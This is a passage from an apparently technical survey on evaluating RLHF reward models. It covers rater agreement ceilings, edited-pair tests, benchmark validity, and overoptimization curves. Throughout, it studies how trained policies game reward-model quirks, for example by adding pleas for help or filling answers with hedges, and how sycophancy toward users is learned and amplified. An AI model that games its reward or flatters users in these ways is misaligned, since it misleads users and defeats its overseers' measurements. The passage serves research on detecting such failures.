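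For a given pair, let p be the share of raters who would choose the more popular summary, so p is at least 1/2. A predictor that doesn't know which rater is judging can do no better than to name the popular summary every time, and it will then match a randomly chosen rater with probability p. Two independent raters agree if both choose the popular summary or both choose the other one, which has probability

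a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If every pair divided the raters equally, this would be the agreement ceiling. With raters agreeing 68.6% of the time, it comes to 80.5%.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, and this lowers the ceiling because p is a concave function of a. The extreme case is a set where raters are unanimous on 37% of pairs and evenly split on the other 63%. Two raters then agree 0.37 + 0.63/2, or 68.6%, of the time. The best predictor does no better, because nobody can predict a coin toss. For an average agreement rate A between raters, the ceiling therefore lies in the range

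A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is between 60.4% and 72.8% for the trained policy's summaries and between 66.9% and 79.1% for news. A predictor that copied one randomly chosen rater on each pair would score exactly A, the inter-rater agreement rate. Matching that rate therefore shows only that the reward model predicts the raters' choices about as well as one of the raters would. On the smaller supervised model's pairs, the reward model's 70.8% could be at the ceiling or almost ten points below it.

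On pairs from that same model, the majority vote of a group of at least three raters matched another rater 74.4% of the time (±2.0). If the raters were always either unanimous or evenly split, a majority vote would have done no better than one rater, at 68.6%. If every pair split them 80.5 to 19.5, a majority of three would match another rater 74.4% of the time, as observed. This suggests that the ceiling on agreement with a single rater is at least 74%, with the reward model a few points below it. The estimate is rough because some groups may have been larger than three and the rates come from somewhat different sets of pairs. The researchers' own choices also hint that the reward model is below the ceiling, since they agreed with it 78.0% of the time and with the groups 84.4% of the time.

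A reward model can also be easier to exploit than a rater with the same agreement rate, because it makes the same mistake every time, whereas a rater's random slips give a policy little to exploit.

The ceiling isn't fixed by the task, either. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the original disagreement must have come from things they had missed or standards they could settle by talking.

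### Flaws that every output shares

Stiennon and colleagues took both summaries in each pair from the same policy, which prevents a predictor from scoring well just by recognizing which policy wrote a summary. If one policy beats another in 80% of comparisons, a predictor that recognizes the better policy's style and always picks it will agree with raters 80% of the time, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

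Comparing two summaries from the same policy can hide a reward-model error. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any summary that includes a plea for help, and a policy has learned to include one in every summary. Both summaries in a pair from this policy get the 3 points, so the difference between their scores doesn't change, and neither does the reward model's measured agreement with raters. But if one of these summaries is compared with a human-written reference that has no plea and would otherwise score the same, the 3 points raise the summary's predicted win rate from 50% to 95%.

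The check also gets weaker as training makes the flaw more common. If a share f of the policy's outputs have the flaw, the probability that only one of two random outputs has it is 2f(1 − f). That is 50% when half the outputs have the flaw, 18% when 90% do, and 2% when 99% do.

To catch a flaw that the trained policy's outputs share, people need to compare those outputs with others, such as the starting model's or, as in Stiennon and colleagues' optimization curve, human-written ones. Pairs from a single policy are still useful for checking whether the reward model can judge individual outputs.

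### High scores in a chat assistant

The best-known study of these problems outside summarization is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

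The first check was calibration on held-out conversations. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident.

However, accuracy fell when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored highly, and it fell further as they raised the minimum score. Their reasons are that good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Of these, only the shortage of data is a weakness of the reward model.

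The same ambiguity affects another of their results. Their final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest assistant (which had no reinforcement learning), 70% of those from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart, which is plausible. Confirming it would require knowing how often crowdworkers agree with each other on each of the three sets.

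Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that compared two policies trained with identical settings on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One policy's comparisons all came from the earliest assistant, while the other's were an even mix from the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mix. Since the amount of data was the same, the labels on better replies must have corrected something in the reward model, so difficulty can't have been the whole problem.

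Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training, which avoids the blind spot of pairs drawn from a single policy. The reward model's scores greatly overestimated how much people would prefer the later snapshots, but much of the gap came from a difference in the conversations rather than from misjudged replies. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation written by other models, while in the crowdworkers' test the snapshots wrote all the replies. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the gap shrank considerably.

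Some of the gap between predicted and actual win rates may also come from adding up score differences. Suppose snapshot C scores 2 points above B, B scores 2 points above A, and each difference correctly predicts an 88% win rate. C then scores 4 points above A, which predicts a 98% win rate, but people's real preference for C over A may well be weaker. In that case, attributing the whole gap to reward-model error would overstate that error.

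A single failure can be hard to attribute, as in an example from Bai and colleagues. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other gives a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the real number is 270). The reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that the example was off-distribution, since a person wrote both replies and the reward models had been trained only on model-written text.

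Alternatively, the crowdworkers might have made the same choice. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and report that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that learned to score replies with dead links highly would agree with these workers more often. Showing the election example to the crowdworkers would show whether the fault was reward-model error or human misjudgment.

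### Checks that need no new labels

Collecting human comparisons at every stage of training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a second reward model as a substitute. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimized policies against the "train" reward model and scored the results with the "test" reward model, which had no influence on the policy. They repeated this with seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of test reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

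Early in training, the two scores agreed closely. Later, the train score exceeded the other by a growing margin, which suggests that the policy had found errors specific to the train reward model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The same crowdworkers produced both halves of the data, so any misjudgment they share should appear in both reward models. A gap between the scores is therefore evidence of reward-model error rather than human misjudgment. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence against reward-model error, because the two reward models start from the same kind of language model and learn from similar conversations, so they may share errors that people would reject. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Scores from different reward models also have no common zero, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average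 score on a fixed set of examples.

An even easier check is to compare the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data. At an earlier stage of the project, the policy's scores on helpfulness prompts were well within the range of the training comparisons. On prompts meant to provoke harm, they were near the top of the range, where the reward model had little training data. Policies from that period would tell users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

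Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the labels. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Neither the raters nor the reward model had made an obvious mistake, but the question the raters were asked was a poor one for training a policy.

### Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimization

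Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with better and worse responses. This makes sense only if a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much a policy improves, using a simulation in which another reward model stands in for the human raters. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the standard for the other nine. For every pairing, they measured accuracy and the share of the achievable improvement that a policy gained. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could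 produce quite different policies.

For PPO, the reward model's accuracy was most informative on test pairs whose better response came from near the top of the quality range and whose worse response came from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can judge very good responses. This fits Bai and colleagues' concern about high scores, and it means a benchmark full of easy pairs tests the reward model on the wrong comparisons.

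In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with real tasks. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The gold labels come from sources such as answer checks, rubrics and language-model judges instead of ordinary raters' preferences, so the benchmark can't separate reward-model error from human misjudgment.

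The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well. Across 113 reward models, its score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The results for PPO were very different, as the table shows for four of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tried with it. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

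| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, high score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on a Tulu model, middling score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks. Training with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score barely raised this, while training with one that scored 23 points lower raised it by six points. Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but among the 14 that scored above 49 on the benchmark, those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse PPO results (a correlation of about −0.7).

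That negative number partly reflects which reward models Malik and colleagues tested. They attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Two lineages can differ only in their later training, as with Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct, which share a base model. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

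The contrast between the two methods may arise from the outputs they produce. In best-of-16, every candidate is an ordinary output of the starting model. PPO changes the policy, which can then produce outputs that were rare or absent at the start. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on these new ones. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

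The PPO results probably also look better than a developer's would. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from training runs with various settings, so if a policy improved and then got worse, the reported score comes from before the decline. A developer who used the reward model's score to decide when to stop might have trained past that point.

### Preferences between equally good answers

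A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still make errors that a policy can exploit. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good answers. One popular reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below its score for a player who won nothing.

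Some researchers split a reward model's accuracy into two parts. Discriminative ability is how often the reward model scores a better answer higher than a worse one by more than a small tolerance. Specificity is how often it scores two equally good answers within that tolerance of each other. On the part of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per question, four popular reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%.

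A reward model can have high discriminative ability and low specificity, as a simple example shows. Suppose the average scores of good and bad answers are one point apart, and the reward model adds a quirk to each answer's score, distributed uniformly between −0.5 and +0.5. It will never rank a bad answer above a good one. With a tolerance of ε points, its discriminative ability (how often a good answer outscores a bad one by more than ε) is 1 − ε²/2, and its specificity (how often two equally good answers score within ε of each other) is ε(2 − ε). For ε = 0.1, these are 99.5% and 19%. A policy that already gives good answers can still gain up to a full point by learning the quirk, as much as it would gain from turning an average bad answer into an average good one.

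Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether policies do this. They built a set of comparisons in which the preferred answer in 80% of pairs was the one that followed instructions better. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the resulting reward model first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. One answer to a riddle began as "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and became harder to follow as training went on.

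It isn't obvious whether this failure is reward-model error or human misjudgment. Raters did favor hedging when they labeled the pairs, so the reward model had learned a real preference. But none of the pairs compared a correct, confident answer with a wrong, hedged one, so the labels didn't show how raters would weigh correctness against hedging. The reward model had to extrapolate, and the policy exploited the result. If raters would reject the hedge-filled answers, the failure counts as reward-model error.

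The proposed remedy is to group answers whose scores are probably too close to distinguish and give every answer in a group the same reward. The researchers estimate the uncertainty in the scores by scoring each answer four times with random parts of the network switched off. With four real reward models, three tests and two strengths of KL penalty, grouping gave better policies in 10 of 24 comparisons and no clear difference in the other 14. Each result averages only three runs, so even a large gap between averages may count as no clear difference. In one case, a single collapsed run pulled the average mathematics score down from 51.6 to 33.4. All the policies also started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

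Ordinary agreement rates tend not to reveal a reward model's oversensitivity because researchers discard ties. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers, they excluded comparisons where either was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues dropped ties and the weakest preferences from their data. Keeping those pairs would let a researcher check whether the reward model gives similar scores to answers that people consider equal. But if raters missed an error in one of the answers, the reward model may be right to score it lower.

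## Edited response pairs and the labels behind the reward model

Agreement rates show how often a reward model's choices differ from people's, but not why. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so a researcher can't tell which difference decided either choice. To remove most of this uncertainty, the researcher can create an edited pair by changing one feature of a response and keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. People then choose the better version, and the reward model scores both.

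If only the reward model scores the changed version higher, the reward model is wrong. If people prefer it too, researchers need a gold label to tell whether those people are misjudging it. For example, people may just like bulleted lists, in which case giving them lists is fine.

### Edited summaries

Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits to improve existing summaries. Other raters, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. In a summary about someone pining for a former partner, an editor replaced "a guy" with "my ex", and the reward model's score rose by 0.69 points, which predicts that people would prefer the new version 67% of the time.

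The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ for edits that shortened the summary. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model favored it only 62.6% of the time. Unless shortening edits were rare, the reward model must have favored the other edits slightly more often than people did, or the averages would not be so close. People also preferred shortening edits less often than edits in general, perhaps because they like longer summaries or because it is harder to improve a summary by cutting it. Neither explanation accounts for the reward model's rate being about 14 points lower than the human rate on the same kind of edit.

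For some other pairs, the researchers decided in advance which version was better and tested only the reward models. Both models nearly always scored an original summary higher than one that swapped the roles of the people in it. They did worse at comparing the post's title with the same title repeated twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the larger model did so only 58.4% of the time.

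One of these tests used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added a pointless "What should I do?" to the human-written summary. The small reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while the larger one did so 74.5% of the time.

This preference resembles the pleas for help that end the overoptimized summaries, although the policy that wrote those summaries was trained against an earlier version of the small reward model. The final version was trained on many more comparisons, including over 8,000 between summaries from policies optimized against the earlier version, and it still favored the question. But most of those 8,000 comparisons were between summaries from the same policy, which can hide a trait that both summaries share. The earlier version may well have had the same preference, but the published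 tests don't cover that version, and they include no human ratings of the added question. Calling the preference a reward-model error assumes that raters would have found the question out of place, which seems safe given their instructions.

### Five features of chatbot answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models judge the same edited pairs. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, to keep the effects of rewriting itself out of the result. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four open reward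 models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was lowest for lists, at 12.6%. Both the models and people strongly favored lists, and nothing in the study suggests that this preference is a mistake. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs.

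Some disagreement is inevitable because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. Suppose 70% of people would prefer one version in every pair. A panel of three would then pick the less popular version 22% of the time, so a perfect reward model would appear wrong on 22% of pairs. If people were evenly split, the model would appear wrong on half. Noise alone shouldn't push the rate above 50%, so the results for jargon and vagueness are good evidence of reward-model error.

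The result for sycophancy is harder to interpret. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. The reward models may have favored flattery in the wrong pairs, or people may have been nearly indifferent, which would make their majority vote close to a coin toss. Having a second panel judge the same pairs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Commercial language models that the researchers used as judges differed clearly from people, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. This is a reason for caution about any study that replaces human raters with a language model.

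Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used a list, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

For example, technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, so raters who prefer expert answers tend to choose those with more jargon. An edited pair varies the jargon without changing the expertise, and people then see that the jargon adds nothing. A reward model that has learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality will still score the answer with more jargon highly. This is reward-model error even though it originates in the labels, because the raters chose sensibly and the model learned the wrong pattern from their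 choices. However, the training collection pools several datasets, and language models produced some of the labels, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the original labelers and the new panel.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward models by training them on new pairs in which they had added one of the features to the worse answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, two features the reward models had not favored more than people did. Without the comparison to human judgments, the lower preference for lists would have looked like a success, even though it moved the reward models further from what people want.

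### Pairs with a known correct answer

Some newer reward models penalize length, which older ones tended to reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. They used an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one padded to more than twice that length. An older reward model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, but often picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

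The same researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Adding this hedge to the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

These results show that the reward models depart from the gold label, but nobody showed the pairs to people, and raters might also prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The developers' data selection is a more likely source of the bias against length than the raters are, but the raters could well be the source of the bias against hedging.

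Fein and colleagues could remove some of these preferences without retraining. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, h, before computing its score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over unhedged ones, and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction p. They then removed that direction from each response before scoring it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

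The method reduced the preferences related to length, hedging and the order of answers, but it did not work well on sycophancy or the preference for particular language models' writing styles. When the method works, it shows that the reward model stores the preference in a simple form, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. A bias learned accurately from a rater could be stored just as simply as an error introduced by the reward model.

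Researchers who pick features by hand will miss the ones they didn't think of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated search that generates explanations for a reward model's choices and filters them with counterfactual checks, which essentially test whether the choice changes when the supposed reason does. From 50 response pairs, the search produced six candidate ways to game one reward model. These candidates are more specific than "length" or "confidence", so researchers can more easily write edited pairs for them. People would still have to judge those pairs to determine which preferences only the reward model has.

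### What the labels reward

To see whether raters taught a reward model a preference, a researcher can examine the comparisons it learned from. In 2023, a group of researchers did this for sycophancy, using the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

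P(people prefer a to b) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ ).

Each φ is +1 if reply *a* has more of the feature, −1 if reply *b* does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α measures how much the feature counts when the others stay the same. This formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed the probability that raters preferred a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though truthfulness also helped. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded sycophancy a little. The regression can't prove this, because agreeable replies may have been better in some way that none of the 23 features captured, and GPT-4 may have described some replies wrongly.

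The same researchers ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and the researchers compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

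Crowdworkers judged only the second kind of pair, so the 95% can't be attributed to either reward-model error or human misjudgment. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the truth is known here, if people and the reward model both prefer the agreeing reply, that preference counts as human misjudgment.

Two details of the design limit this conclusion. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, so it may have been especially good at exploiting reward-model error. The crowdworkers also had no internet access and were judging an argument on an unfamiliar subject. They were not the people who held the misconception, and a real user who held it would also enjoy being told they were right.

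Another result suggests that the Claude 2 reward model could often recognize the truth but gave it too little weight. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model picked fewer sycophantic replies. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they also generated 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the kept replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the judge always preferred the truth. The comparison included no human judges, so it doesn't show how much of the 50-point difference the reward model learned from people and how much came from its own errors.

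Raters also reward confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also affected which errors they marked. This makes it risky to use ordinary raters' error reports as gold labels, because the reports can contain the bias under study. The researchers also found early signs that RLHF makes outputs disproportionately assertive. Reward models that penalize hedging, as in the 2026 tests, may partly be reproducing human preferences accurately.

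Checking whether raters agree with one another won't catch a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about the state raters are in while they work. People who label under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and removing raters who disagree with the rest will leave it in place.

### When the reward model overrules the labels

When a reward model's scores contradict the labels it was trained on, the error is sometimes in the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied this in *SEAL*, using 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons and two versions of an open reward model, only one of which was trained on those comparisons.

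They first ran a regression on the reward model's scores, whereas the sycophancy researchers had run theirs on people's choices. GPT-4 marked each response for 19 features, and the "feature imprint" is the number of points a feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. Training on the comparisons raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. A researcher could run both regressions on the same features and pairs, then compare the results. A feature that affects the reward model's scores much more than the raters' choices would be a good candidate for an edited-pair test.

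The second measure, "alignment resistance", is the share of pairs in which the trained reward model gives the higher score to the response the human rejected, which was 26%. The table divides the pairs by whether the reward model matched the human label before and after training. GPT-4 detected no relevant difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, so the last column describes only the remaining pairs.

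| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

In the pairs that never matched, GPT-4 agreed with the reward model about two-thirds of the time. Many of those labels may be wrong, in which case the reward model was right to disagree. But GPT-4 and the reward model are both language models, and they could share a bias that people don't have, as the language-model judges' preference for flattery shows. Revel and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity. When they checked pairs by hand, they also found that the two responses were often hard to tell apart, so some of the 26% is ordinary noise. Careful experts could judge a sample from the last row to determine how much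 of the 26% is human misjudgment.

They also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only a change in how positive a response sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new mismatch by 12% or 13%. But they didn't ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, and people may also prefer a more positive-sounding version.

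### How training enlarges a small bias

Optimization against a perfect reward model can produce a policy that shows a feature in nearly every answer, even if that feature changes raters' choices by only six points. The feature's frequency alone therefore doesn't show that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this mathematically. They start from a known result about the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. In the notation used earlier, where β is the strength of the penalty, this policy is

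π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Every output's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its score. Now take the simplest case, in which a feature such as flattery adds δ points to a response's score and has no connection with anything else that affects the score. The formula then gives

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(δ/β).

Suppose raters choose the flattering version of a response 56% of the time, and the reward model reproduces that preference exactly. Then δ = log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With β = 0.05, as in the summarization runs, the odds of a flattering answer grow by a factor of about 124. A policy that began by flattering users in 10% of its answers would end up flattering them in 93%. The reward model has no error in this example, and a new panel of raters comparing the two versions would still prefer the flattering one only 56% of the time.

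Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and features are rarely so independent, but the calculation is still useful as a check. A researcher can measure people's preference for a feature with edited pairs, work out how far an accurate reward model would push the policy, and compare that with the policy's actual behavior. If the feature is much more common than predicted, the reward model has probably exaggerated people's preference for it, but high frequency alone is not evidence of this.

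A majority preference among raters isn't always enough to make the policy more sycophantic. With light training, the direction of the change depends on the average of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the sycophantic reply, over pairs in which one reply agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the sycophantic reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth. The average is −0.11, so an accurate reward model would make the policy slightly less sycophantic, even though most raters prefer the sycophantic reply in most pairs. With heavier training, a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can reverse this and make the policy more sycophantic.

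Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

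The paper concludes that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and isn't a failure of reward modeling. The experiments don't establish this, because they measure the preferences of the reward models, not of the people whose judgments trained them. The theory attributes the bias to people by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which has no errors of its own. The paper does suggest a way to test one human cause. Raters who share a user's misconception will tend to approve replies that repeat it, and this should happen most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. If so, training on someone else's judgments should produce a less sycophantic reward model.

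### Sycophancy that was already there

Both explanations assume that training on preferences produced the behavior, which is now in doubt for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open language models. Their three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came in a later stage that used no human preferences and rewarded answers a program could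 check.

These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't show what optimizing against a reward model would have done. Findings also differ on when in training the behavior begins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did drop answers. But in Yang and colleagues' version of this test, untuned models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than after supervised fine-tuning. Untuned models are not built to hold a conversation, so how they respond to objections may depend heavily on how a researcher sets up the exchange.

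Researchers therefore need to measure a behavior in the starting model before they attribute it to errors by the reward model or the raters. But a high starting level doesn't rule out such errors, because preference training is also supposed to remove bad behavior the model already has. In the five comparisons where the score didn't rise, preference training lowered it by at most 5.8 points.

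## Simulations in which the rater is artificial

Studies with real people rarely collect a reward-model score, a human rating and a gold label for the same outputs, so researchers can seldom tell how much of a policy's gaming comes from the reward model and how much from the raters. In a simulation, a program replaces the raters, and researchers can rule out one of the two errors. They can define the program's ratings as correct, so that all gaming comes from the reward model, or use a reward model that copies the program perfectly, so that all gaming comes from the program's mistakes. However, the program may not make the same mistakes as people.

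### A rater that is right by definition

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against these smaller models, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both the smaller reward model and the gold one.

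The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, as human ratings had in the 2020 summarization project. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. These curves fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

Here *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the gains erode. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

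Suppose, using invented values, that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks 1 standard deviation above its starting value at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 at 9 nats, or the best of about 22,000 answers, and to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning, with invented values of 0.45 for *a* and 0.15 for *b*, the gold score peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gain of 1.1. A developer who saw only the smaller reward model's score would see no peak in either case.

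Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. For reinforcement learning, *a* barely changed with size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from the smaller *b*. Because *b* appears in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 245 and raises the gain from 1.1 to 1.9.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues, who used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, later gave one. Their formula contains a logarithm because a set of M comparisons covers at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution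 lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. That limit is 4.2 for 3,000 comparisons and only 5.2 for 300,000.

A larger policy was no more prone to overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

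### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the reward model isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the predicted gain that is real is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

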